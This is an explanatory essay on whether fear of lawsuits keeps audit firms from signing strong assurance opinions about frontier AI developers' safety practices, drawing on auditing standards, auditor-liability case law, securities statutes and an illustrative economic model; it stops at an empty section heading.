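# Auditor liability and the willingness to sign strong assurance opinions on frontier AI safety

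## What an assurance opinion promises and why liability may deter it

An assurance opinion is an independent firm's signed conclusion about someone else's claim. The most familiar kind is the audit opinion on a listed company's accounts. Management prepares the figures, an accounting firm examines them, and investors who will never see the company's books use the opinion to judge how far to trust the figures. Firms also give opinions on sustainability reports and legal compliance.

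Many developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. They then state that they have followed it, but for the most part only their own staff can tell whether they have. Six AI companies have pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), but a pledge to hire an auditor does not determine what the auditor will sign.

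A firm whose opinion proves wrong can face lawsuits, and the losses from a serious AI failure could exceed everything the firm owns. The claim at issue is that fear of this liability keeps firms from giving strong opinions on frontier AI safety, and that nobody will sign one until the law caps damages, creates a safe harbor (a rule that protects signers who meet stated conditions from some legal claims), or makes insurance obtainable.

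### The company, the signer and everyone else

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s international standard for accountants who provide assurance on anything other than historical accounts. Competent practitioners from other professions can also use it if they meet comparable rules on ethics and quality control. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. In the AI case, the developer is responsible for the matter under examination, and the assurance provider examines the developer's claim and signs the conclusion. The third party is the people the provider expects to use the report, such as customers, investors, regulators or the public. The developer can be one of these users but never the only one, since the purpose is to raise somebody else's confidence.

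The developer may also hire and pay the provider. The provider then has a contract with the developer but not with most of the people who use the opinion. When people act on an opinion they did not commission, lawyers call it third-party reliance. Some of the largest losses after an AI failure could fall on these people, who paid the provider nothing and agreed to no terms. A provider can sometimes narrow the audience by stating that its report is only for named users and restricting who receives it, but this helps little when the opinion is meant to reassure the public.

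### Three services for one claim

Suppose a developer states that, before releasing a model, it ran all twelve tests its frontier AI framework requires. An outside firm could offer the developer three services.

The lightest is agreed-upon procedures, the subject of IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The firm and the client agree on a list of checks, the client acknowledges that they suit the purpose, and the firm carries them out and reports the results. Those results must be facts that someone else could verify, and the firm gives no opinion or conclusion. Here the firm might look up the date of each of the twelve tests in the developer's logs, report that eleven were dated before the release and one two days after it, and leave readers to decide whether the late date matters.

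In a limited assurance engagement, the firm reaches a conclusion with less work than a full examination would take. It concentrates on the areas where the claim is likely to be wrong. It can rely on interviews and broad comparisons, look at fewer items and leave the developer's internal controls untested. For the twelve tests, it might talk to the evaluation team, read the release checklist and open the logs of three or four tests. If a date looks wrong, it has to investigate further until it can conclude either that the claim is probably sound or that it is materially false. The firm then signs a conclusion in negative form, stating that nothing has come to its attention that causes it to believe that the developer skipped a required test. The IAASB also requires the firm to tell readers that this level of assurance is substantially lower than that of a reasonable assurance engagement.

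Reasonable assurance requires the firm to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The firm starts by identifying how the claim could be false. The developer might have skipped a test, run it on an earlier version of the model or with weaker settings, or written the log afterwards. The firm must then understand the developer's controls, such as a software rule that blocks a release until every test has a result, and must do more than ask staff whether they exist. If it plans to rely on a control, or if no other check would be enough, it must test whether the control worked in practice. It would probably also check that the tested version matches the released one, and repeat some of the tests. It then signs an opinion in positive form, stating that the developer ran, in all material respects, every test that the framework requires. A strong opinion is one that gives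 this level of assurance or higher.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for AI companies. The lowest, labelled limited assurance, is a review of one system over a few weeks or months, mostly through the same kind of interface that customers use. The second takes months at least and includes repeating a sample of the developer's own evaluations. The third is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models. The fourth adds continuous verification designed to catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditor. Unlike the accountants' two levels, each step widens the subject, from one system towards the whole company, as well as raising the confidence. A firm could therefore give reasonable assurance on the narrow claim about twelve tests long before anyone can reach the top two levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider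 not yet technically achievable.

Even the positive form is not a guarantee. The accountants' institute ICAEW states in *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* that absolute assurance cannot exist because the risk never falls to nil. The levels also don't correspond to percentages. Limited assurance can lie anywhere from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited opinions may rest on very different amounts of work. A firm can also mix the levels, for example by giving reasonable assurance on eight automated tests and limited assurance on four that depend on expert judgment, or it can sign with an exception for one test it could not confirm.

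Suppose someone later discovers that the developer ran the twelfth test on an earlier version of the model. The dates listed in the agreed-upon procedures report are still right. The limited assurance conclusion may also still be true, because it described what the firm had noticed, so anyone suing over it would have to argue that a competent firm would have noticed more. The reasonable assurance opinion may be false. Even then, the firm was not negligent if it took the care a competent professional would take, but anyone suing can start from a false statement that the firm signed. This difference in wording is the clearest reason to expect liability to deter firms most from signing strong opinions.

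None of the three services is an assurance that the model is safe. The developer may have run all twelve tests and still missed a danger that a thirteenth would have revealed. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a policy paper from a study group at the University of Tokyo, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn of a gap between society's expectation that AI services will work perfectly and the restricted assurance that an audit can give. After a disaster, people who had taken "the company followed its framework" to mean "the model is safe" would be among those looking for someone to sue.

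### Who can pursue a signer

- Contract claims: the client sues because the firm did not do the work that it had agreed to do.
- Negligence claims by others: people who relied on the opinion without hiring the firm sue because it took less care than a competent professional would.
- Securities claims: investors sue under the laws on what companies tell the market, where the opinion formed part of that information.
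- Discipline: a regulator or professional body fines the firm, or suspends or bars it from practice.

An auditor can fear a lawsuit over an opinion that is too harsh as well as one that is too favorable. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the danger with a suit by the audited company over findings that the auditor reached in good faith but that hurt the company's products or share price. Outsiders would normally sue over an opinion that was too favorable. The distinction matters for any remedy because a clause in the engagement contract can remove only the client's own claims, which makes it easier for the auditor to be frank. The contract does not bind outsiders, so only a change in the law could remove their claims, and that protection might lead an auditor to sign favorable opinions too readily.

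### The argument that liability deters

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI auditors may rationally decline to audit the highest-risk systems, where an independent check would be most valuable. Their reasons are that auditors typically have much less capital than developers or insurers, and that the AI market is so large that an auditor's liability could be far out of proportion to its fee and its part in the harm. They suggest a narrow safe harbor but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable.

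Ema and colleagues, the Japanese group, had reached much the same view in 2023. They imagine an auditor who gives a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, which then causes an accident. The auditor may have taken due care and still have been wrong. If the responsibility is too heavy, they write, very few would be willing to do such audits, so policymakers should consider exemptions or an insurance system. They add that because AI audits are technically hard and the institutions around them are immature, the responsibility can be too great for the fee, so more demand for audits may not produce more auditors.

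Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on reasoning rather than observation. Neither group supports its argument with an example of a firm that turned down an AI engagement because of liability. The Japanese paper has six authors, three of whom work at the accounting firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, and the long author list of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models. These writers know the trade, but they would also have reason to want legal protection whether or not its absence was deterring anyone.

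Thin capital does not by itself explain why a firm would refuse to sign an opinion. If a hypothetical firm charges $1 million for an opinion and faces a 0.5 percent chance of a $1 billion award against it, the expected award is $5 million, five times the fee. A firm rich enough to pay in full would refuse the work. But a firm with only $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100,000, well below the fee. Such a firm is partly judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. If only money mattered, the threat of a lawsuit should deter the large accounting firm and leave the small specialist too willing to sign. This calculation leaves out the harm bankruptcy would do to the specialist's founders and their reputations, which may be what they actually fear.

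### Taking the work, choosing the level, doing it well

People often use "deter" for three different responses to liability. An audit firm that fears a lawsuit might refuse the engagement, or offer limited assurance when the developer wanted reasonable assurance. It might also sign the strong opinion but do more work to support it, checking every log and keeping careful records to defend itself in court. The public loses a check in the first case, gets a weaker one in the second and a better one in the third. Evidence that strict liability makes auditors more careful therefore does not show whether it also makes them refuse engagements, and the number of refusals does not measure the quality of the opinions that firms still sign.

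Both papers argue that liability may deter firms by leading them to refuse to provide assurance. Neither argues that liability will make firms move from reasonable to limited assurance, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The rules leave room for such a step mainly at the start, when a firm and its client can agree on limited assurance if it would be meaningful to users. Once they have agreed on reasonable assurance, the firm needs a good justification for a change. The IAASB's examples are a change in what users need and a misunderstanding about the nature of the work. Fear of litigation also doesn't affect how much evidence is enough, because the firm must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and the definition of that risk expressly excludes losses from lawsuits. If liability lowers the level of assurance, it probably does so in the negotiation before anyone signs a contract, which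 outsiders seldom see.

For some AI claims, limited assurance may not be a workable alternative. The IAASB accepts that the consequences of a wrong conclusion can be so grave that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to users. Claims about catastrophic risk are obvious candidates. For such claims, a firm worried about liability would have to choose between giving a strong opinion and giving no assurance.

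### The rival explanation

A firm may sign a weak opinion mainly because it lacks definite criteria for judging the developer, or enough evidence to apply them, rather than because it fears being sued. Under the IAASB's rules, a firm may accept an assurance engagement only if it expects to obtain the evidence it needs and the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. A framework that names twelve tests and states how to run them would probably qualify. If the developer has promised only "appropriate testing", two firms could study the same records and disagree about whether it kept the promise, with no way to settle the matter. Brundage and colleagues and Ema and colleagues both describe such gaps alongside the liability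 problem.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If liability is the obstacle, firms should avoid strong opinions even where the criteria are clear, and a cap on damages should make them more willing to sign. If the obstacle is missing criteria, a cap will change nothing. Limited assurance does not solve that problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. A firm that has agreed to give reasonable assurance also may not switch to limited assurance because it cannot find enough evidence. Where suitable criteria are absent, firms that follow the rules should be offering agreed-upon procedures at most. If they instead give limited assurance on well-defined claims, the more likely reasons are liability or clients who want a quicker and cheaper service.

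In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because missing standards also make lawsuits riskier for firms. In a negligence claim, a court asks what a competent professional would have done. As long as AI assurance has no settled practice, a firm cannot know the answer when it signs. A detailed standard for the work would lower that risk without changing liability law.

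## Court rulings and statutes: who can sue an auditor, and for what

Judges in the United States and England have argued for about a century over when outsiders with no contract with an auditor can sue it for careless work. Much depends on what the outsider lost. Someone who lost money on a loan often has no claim for negligence, while someone who was physically injured may well have one. Investors who bought shares in a public offering may be able to sue the auditor without proving negligence.

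### Outsiders who lose money

Fred Stern & Co. borrowed heavily to import rubber. Early in 1924 its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million. They gave the company 32 numbered copies, knowing that it would show them to banks and other creditors. The company was insolvent. An employee had written about $707,000 of fictitious sales into the ledger by hand, and a junior auditor had added them to the total without checking them. Ultramares, a finance company, asked for a certified balance sheet, relied on it in lending to Stern, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' negligence.

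In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals agreed that the evidence showed a careless audit but set the verdict aside. He wrote that if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who might read their certificate, one blunder could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which public weighers certified the wrong weight for a shipment of beans and the buyer overpaid. The weighers had to pay because they had made the certificate for that buyer and given him a copy, whereas nobody had mentioned Ultramares to Touche.

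Cardozo held that the lender could still sue for fraud. The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and had added that "in our opinion" it gave a true view of the company's finances. Cardozo held that a person who vouches for a fact from their own knowledge is liable if it is false, even if they believed it. An opinion is fraudulent only if the signer did not genuinely hold it, though a jury may infer that they didn't if their grounds for it were very flimsy. The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. The ruling protected auditors who made honest mistakes, but it protected them less when they certified something as a known fact than when they gave an opinion.

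American courts later divided over how far to follow Cardozo. The California Supreme Court surveyed their approaches in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). At least nine states required plaintiffs to have a contract with the auditor or something close to one. Three state high courts had endorsed a duty to readers whom the auditor could foresee. The most widely followed approach, supported by at least 17 state and federal decisions, lay between these two.

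The New York Court of Appeals restated the state's rule in *Credit Alliance Corp. v Andersen & Co* (1985), which decided two lenders' claims together. Credit Alliance had lent money on the basis of accounts that overstated the borrower's assets, but it had not dealt directly with the auditor. European American Bank had lent on similar accounts, and it alleged that its borrower's auditor had met and spoken with it often about the audits. The court dismissed Credit Alliance's negligence claim and let the bank's go ahead. An outsider must now show that the auditor knew the accounts were for a particular purpose, knew that a particular party intended to rely on them for that purpose, and did something that linked the auditor to that party. The link is hard to prove. In *Sec. Pac. v. Peat Marwick* (1992), a lender to a retail chain lost in the same court because its unsolicited phone call to the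 auditor did not make their relationship close enough.

The middle approach comes from Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. An auditor who negligently supplies false information is liable to the limited group of people whom the auditor intends to guide, or knows the client intends to guide. They can recover only losses from the transaction the auditor had in mind or a substantially similar one. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor can be liable to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the auditor takes the job on the express understanding that only one named bank will see the report, other lenders cannot sue. An auditor who does an ordinary annual audit for no stated purpose is generally not liable to outsiders, even though auditors know that companies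 show audited accounts to lenders.

The New Jersey Supreme Court set the widest duty for auditors in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). In 1972 Harry and Barry Rosenblum sold their catalog showrooms to Giant Stores and took Giant's shares as payment. Giant had recorded assets it did not own and left out large debts, and its auditor, Touche Ross, had approved the accounts. The shares became worthless. The court let the Rosenblums pursue a negligence claim. It held that an auditor who puts no limit on who may use its opinion owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The duty would not cover an investor who got the accounts some other way.

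The judges doubted that this would ruin auditors, who already faced claims from buyers in public offerings and had apparently insured against them. They also expected the rule to lead to more thorough audits. New Jersey's legislature replaced the rule in 1995. An accountant is now liable to an outsider for negligence only if it knew when the client engaged it, or agreed later, that this outsider would use its work for a specific transaction. The accountant must also have known that the outsider intended to rely on the work, and have told the outsider that it understood this.

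The statute was decisive in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* (2012). Cast Art, a maker of figurines, had merged with a rival after seeing accounts audited by KPMG. It then discovered that the rival had been booking sales early. The combined company failed, and a jury awarded Cast Art and its owners $31.8 million. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because KPMG had taken on the audit before the merger talks began and had never agreed that Cast Art could rely on it. Even if KPMG knew that Cast Art needed the accounts, that was not enough to make it liable. *The Privity Law*, by the state accountants' society (NJCPA), cites a 2004 decision in which the court had already read the statute as a deliberate limit on *Rosenblum*.

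The House of Lords, then England's highest court, took a narrow view of auditors' liability in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that the company had actually lost more than £400,000 and that its auditors, Touche Ross, had been careless. The judges held that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and circumstances that make it fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Caparo's claim failed even though it was already a shareholder when it bought many of its shares, because the law required the audit to help shareholders as a body oversee the company's managers, not to help individuals decide whether to buy more shares.

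*Bily* arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer, which made the first mass-market portable computer. The accounting firm Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on Osborne's 1982 accounts showing a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert later put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million and listed over forty faults in the audit. One of the firm's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended sending the board a warning letter, but his superiors did not send one. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, but found it negligent and awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

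The California Supreme Court overturned the award. Only the client can sue a California auditor for ordinary negligence. People in the limited group described by Section 552 can sue for negligent misrepresentation, a false statement that the auditor believed without reasonable grounds. For intentional fraud, the auditor is liable to anyone who could foreseeably rely on the report.

The results differ between the tests. Suppose an auditor knows that its client will use an opinion to seek a $10 million bank loan, but never has any contact with the bank. The bank would probably lose in New York but could sue under Section 552. If the client shows the opinion to someone who wants to buy the whole company, Section 552 would probably not cover the buyer, because the purchase is a different and larger risk than the loan. Only the original *Rosenblum* rule would allow the buyer's claim. Someone who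 got the opinion from a friend and bought a few shares would have no negligence claim under any of the tests.

The California judges feared that unlimited liability would lead auditors to cut their services to young industries, where many companies fail and lawsuits follow regardless of the audit's quality. People now make a similar argument about AI. The California judges faulted the New Jersey judges for predicting better audits without any data, but based their own prediction on legal scholars' reasoning, also without data. The rulings are therefore good evidence of what auditors can be sued for, but not of how auditors respond to that liability.

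### Outsiders who are injured

All these cases concerned people who had lost money. A safety certifier may also face claims from people who were physically injured. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Cardozo held that a carmaker could be liable to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. In *Ultramares*, he distinguished the release of "a physical force" from "the circulation of a thought". Because a certificate consists of words, a certifier might hope for the same protection from liability as an auditor, even after a physical accident.

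Courts have often refused that protection when careless words lead to an injury. The New Jersey Supreme Court described a 1960 case, *Pabon v. Hackensack Auto Sales*, in which a driver complained about his steering and the dealer told him it was normal. The steering wheel later locked and the car hit a pole, and an appeal court let the driver sue over the dealer's false reassurance. An opinion applying Massachusetts law, excerpted in *Economic Harm*, used the usual principles of negligence when a professional's carelessness injures an outsider, but not when the outsider only loses money.

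Two other sections of the Restatement deal with physical harm. Under Section 311, someone who negligently gives false information is liable if a person reasonably acts on it and is physically hurt. The liability extends to others whom the speaker should expect that action to endanger. Section 324A covers services that the provider should recognize as necessary to protect third parties. A provider who performs such a service carelessly is liable for physical harm to those parties or their property if the carelessness increased the danger, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed the third parties, or if the harm occurred because someone relied on the service.

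That reliance can be the client's. If a manufacturer skips its own pressure tests because an outside laboratory has approved a tank's design, and the tank bursts, an injured bystander who had never heard of the laboratory could still have a claim against it, but would not have one under Section 552.

Product certifiers have faced suits of this kind. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters' Laboratories, the testing organization that had approved it. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss his negligence claim before trial. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. She sued the magazine's publisher, which had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. An appeal court held that she could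 sue for negligent misrepresentation but could not hold the publisher liable without fault.

Both rulings allowed the claim to continue, but neither found the certifier liable. The injured person would still have had to prove that the certifier was careless and that this caused the accident. A firm that had only checked whether a company followed its own procedures could also argue that it never undertook to protect the public. That argument would be easier to make for a narrow report on agreed procedures than for an opinion that a product was safe.

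Some of the reasons for protecting auditors from liability are weak when people are physically injured. The California Supreme Court stressed that lenders and investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, demanding security or asking for better terms, but the victim of an explosion could do none of these things. The concern about liability out of all proportion to the auditor's fault still applies, because one error in a safety certificate could injure thousands of people. A court might therefore give a certifier some of the auditors' protection after a catastrophe, but a firm could not count on that when deciding whether to sign.

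### Share offerings and the exemption for weaker reports

A company that wants to sell securities to the American public must normally file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a material falsehood, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets buyers sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrote the sale. Buyers can also sue accountants, engineers, appraisers and "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", but only over the part that these experts prepared or certified, and only if they consented to be named.

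Buyers do not have to prove negligence or scienter (the intent to deceive that a fraud claim requires), and they usually do not have to show that they read the expert's statement. To avoid liability, the expert must prove that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the statement was true. The standard of reasonableness is the care that a prudent person would take in managing their own property. An auditor who did careful work and kept good records can meet this burden.

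Damages under Section 11 can be very large. Suppose a company sells 50 million shares at $20 and the price has fallen to $8 when the buyers sue. The basic measure of damages would be $12 a share, or $600 million. The auditor can reduce this by proving that part of the fall had other causes, and it can never owe more than the offering price. The California Supreme Court saw some merit in these limits because they let an accountant estimate its exposure before it signs. But liability is joint and several, so buyers can collect the whole amount from any one defendant who is liable for the loss. An auditor that pays can ask the others to contribute, but this helps little if the company is bankrupt. Congress relaxed this rule in 1995, but only for outside directors.

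An expert can choose whether to take on this risk. Under the SEC's Rule 436 (eCFR, *Consents required in special cases*), a company that quotes or summarizes an expert's report in its registration statement must file the expert's written consent. An auditor could therefore sign a strong opinion for a company's board or lenders and refuse to let the company use it in a share offering. The big rating agencies refused consent in 2010, after Congress ended an exemption for their ratings. According to SEC (2010) staff guidance, consent became necessary for ratings in prospectuses first filed on or after 22 July of that year.

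Paragraph (c) of the rule is the clearest case of a stronger opinion bringing greater liability. Companies often include accounts for part of a year that an accountant has reviewed but not audited. The accountant's report must state that the review was "substantially less in scope than an audit" and that the accountant expresses no opinion on the accounts as a whole. It also states whether the accountant is aware of any material changes that the accounts need. This is effectively limited assurance. Under paragraph (c), the report does not count as one that an accountant has prepared or certified for the purposes of Section 11.

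Suppose a company overstates its sales by the same method in its audited annual accounts and in its reviewed accounts for the next quarter. Buyers can sue the accounting firm under Section 11, the law's harshest form of liability, only over the annual accounts, for which the firm gave the stronger report. The firm must then prove that it was diligent. Buyers could still accuse the firm of fraud over the quarterly accounts.

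However, the exemption covers only accountants' reviews of interim financial information, not other kinds of limited assurance. If a company quoted a limited assurance report on its safety practices in a registration statement and named the signer as an expert with the signer's consent, Section 11 would apply to that report too. The signer's remaining advantage over one who had given reasonable assurance would be the negative wording of its conclusion.

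eCFR also contains a different kind of exemption, for mining experts. They can identify matters outside their expertise, such as legal or market conditions, on which they relied on information from the company. Those matters then fall outside what the expert has certified. The expert remains liable for the geology. This approach narrows the part of a strong opinion for which the signer answers, and leaves the level of assurance as it was.

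### Fraud claims and the 1995 Act

Section 11 covers securities sold under a registration statement. For other purchases and sales, investors mostly rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the general ban on securities fraud. Section 10(b) has no expert consent rule, so a signer's words can lead to a claim wherever the company publishes them, but investors must prove the signer's state of mind, which is difficult.

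*Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) concerned a small Chicago brokerage whose president had persuaded customers to put money into high-yield accounts that did not exist. He hid the fraud with an office rule that nobody else could open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditor, arguing that a competent auditor would have discovered the rule and asked why it existed. The US Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and not just negligence. It left open whether recklessness would suffice, and the federal appeal courts have since accepted serious forms of it. An auditor that was only negligent should therefore win such a case, but it may have to pay for years of litigation to show that it was not reckless.

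In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that private investors cannot sue someone under Section 10(b) for aiding and abetting a fraud. Central Bank was the trustee for bonds that financed a property development, and it had agreed to delay an independent check on the value of the land securing them. When the issuer defaulted, the bondholders accused the bank of aiding a fraud. Under the ruling, investors can sue only those who violated Section 10(b) themselves, for example by making a misleading statement on which investors relied. An adviser who makes no public statement is therefore much safer from these suits than a firm that signs a public opinion.

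Congress protected defendants further in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. An investor's complaint must now identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and set out facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind. Investors generally have to do this without the defendant's internal documents, because the Act bars them from demanding those documents while a request to dismiss is pending. Evidence that an auditor was reckless is likely to be in its working papers, which outsiders have not seen.

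The Act also changed how much a losing defendant pays. Suppose investors prove losses of $500 million and the jury finds the auditor 10 percent responsible. Under the old rule, the auditor could have had to pay the full $500 million if the company had failed. Under proportionate liability, it owes $50 million unless the jury finds that it knowingly broke the law. If the other defendants cannot pay, the auditor may owe up to 50 percent more, or $75 million in total, plus further amounts to investors of modest means who lost a large part of their wealth. The change applies to claims under the 1934 Act, so an auditor sued under Section 11 remains jointly and severally liable. Researchers have used the reform to measure how auditors behave when their liability falls.

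Finally, the Act created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements such as profit forecasts. Broadly, it protects a forecast that comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or one that investors cannot show the speaker knew to be false. It applies to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* extends it to an "outside reviewer" who is retained by such a company and makes a statement on its behalf. A matching provision does the same for claims under the 1934 Act.

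The safe harbor is of limited use to someone who signs an assurance opinion. An opinion that a company complied with its rules last year is about the past, so the safe harbor does not cover it, even if it comes with warnings. The safe harbor also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Rose observes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies making these offerings do not publish projections because the liability risk is too great. The exclusion did not apply to companies that went public by merging with a listed shell company, and they routinely published projections. The SEC withdrew the safe harbor from those mergers in 2024. The contrast suggests that legal protection can affect what people are willing to state publicly, but it concerns companies' forecasts about themselves, and the companies that chose mergers may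 have differed in other ways.

### When an opinion counts as false

An assurance provider can sign an opinion that is wrong without misstating a fact. The Supreme Court considered how Section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers, and investors argued that what it had said about its contracts was untrue.

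The judges held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it, supports it with a false fact, or misleads by leaving something out. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, a reasonable investor may assume that it has made some meaningful inquiry. The statement could be misleading if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view. Investors must point to particular facts of this kind, and courts must read the opinion together with any qualifications around it.

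Omnicare's statement closely resembled a compliance opinion. The ruling helps a provider who did the work and reached the wrong answer, especially where the answer depended on judgment. It helps less if the provider skipped important steps, because readers of a reasonable assurance opinion expect a thorough examination. A limited assurance report normally describes the smaller amount of work behind it, so readers have less to assume.

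The AmTrust case also raised the question of whether an auditor's standard wording matters to investors at all. The accounting firm BDO gave a clean opinion on the 2013 accounts of AmTrust, an American insurer, and stated that its audit had followed the required professional standards. Investors alleged that BDO's staff had signed off on unfinished work and filled in the records afterwards. In 2023 the federal appeal court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the dismissal of their fraud claim against BDO. The judges considered the statement about standards too general for a reasonable investor to rely on, and found that the investors had not connected the faults in the audit to specific errors in the accounts.

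The ruling implied that an auditor could falsely state that it had done a proper audit and escape liability to investors because the statement was routine. The court agreed to reconsider, and in 2024 it replaced its opinion and revived the claim. It now accepted that BDO's certification could be material, since investors would want to know if an auditor had not done the work it said it had done. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether BDO was liable.

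## Economic models of how liability changes what auditors will do

The New Jersey judges expected wider liability to make auditors more careful, while the California judges expected it to drive them away from young industries. Economists have built models in which either can happen, depending on how much the auditor owns, who receives the damages and whether the client can compensate the auditor with a higher fee.

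### The expected payout

In *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, Gao and Zhang (2017) set out what they call a fairly standard model. A company plans a project that may turn out to be bad, and hires an auditor. The auditor decides how much work to do. More work costs more but lowers the chance of approving a bad project. If the auditor approves one and it fails, investors lose their money and the auditor may have to compensate them.

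The project is bad with probability p, and the auditor does an amount of work a, from 0 to 1. If the project is bad, the auditor approves it with probability γ(1 − a), where γ measures how risky the audit is. The probability of an audit failure, meaning that the auditor approves a bad project, is therefore pγ(1 − a). If 2 percent of projects are bad, γ is 1 and the auditor does three quarters of the possible work, 0.5 percent of audits fail.

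With a limit on what the auditor can pay, the cost of signing becomes:

expected payout = m × q × (the smallest of L, A and K)

Here m is the chance that the provider misses a failure, q is the chance that a court then holds it liable, L is the loss, A is the provider's assets and K is any legal cap on damages. The provider accepts a client if the fee covers the cost of the work plus the expected payout. It then adds work as long as each extra dollar spent cuts the expected payout by more than a dollar.

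The following figures are invented. Suppose that a failure at an AI developer causes a loss of $1 billion. A provider that gives limited assurance misses the failure 1 percent of the time, and courts then hold it liable for the whole loss 5 percent of the time, because it promised little in its report. Its expected payout is 0.01 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $500,000. A provider that gives reasonable assurance does more work and misses the failure only 0.5 percent of the time, but courts then hold it liable 30 percent of the time, because it signed a positive statement that was false. Its expected payout is $1.5 million, three times as much, even though it is half as likely to miss the failure.

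Suppose also that the fee exceeds the cost of the work by $600,000 for limited assurance and by $1 million for reasonable assurance.

| Signer | Expected payout, limited | Expected payout, reasonable | Expected profit, limited | Expected profit, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $1 billion | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $100,000 | −$500,000 |
| Has only $20 million in assets | $10,000 | $30,000 | $590,000 | $970,000 |
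| Can pay in full, but the law caps damages at $50 million | $25,000 | $75,000 | $575,000 | $925,000 |

The wealthy firm will give only limited assurance, while the small firm is willing to sign a reasonable assurance opinion. Missed failures cost society an expected $5 million for each reasonable assurance opinion, but the small firm bears only $30,000 of that. Because the small firm is judgment-proof, it has too little reason to be careful, and injured people can collect the least from it.

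A $50 million cap makes the wealthy firm willing to give reasonable assurance, but it also weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Suppose an extra round of checks costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of missing the failure from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. Without a cap, the checks save the wealthy firm an expected $600,000 in damages, so it does them. With the cap, they save it only $30,000, so it skips them, even though they would prevent an expected $2 million of harm. The cap does not affect the small firm, whose assets are already below it.

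Average profit does not show the risk of bankruptcy. Each reasonable assurance opinion carries a 0.15 percent chance of an award that would bankrupt the small firm. If the firm signs ten a year and the risks are independent, its chance of bankruptcy is about 1.5 percent a year and about 26 percent over twenty years. With limited assurance, the annual chance is about 0.5 percent. Founders who would lose their life's work might well choose the weaker opinion, or none, even though the stronger one is more profitable on average. A liability cap would reassure them only if it was below what the firm could afford to lose.

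The wealthy firm could also charge more. With another $600,000 in fees, reasonable assurance would be as profitable as limited assurance, and a large AI developer could easily pay that. At these figures, liability makes a strong opinion more expensive but does not prevent it. A wealthy firm would refuse at any price a developer would pay only if the possible losses were much larger, or if the firm feared something that a fee cannot cover.

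### Auditors with little to lose

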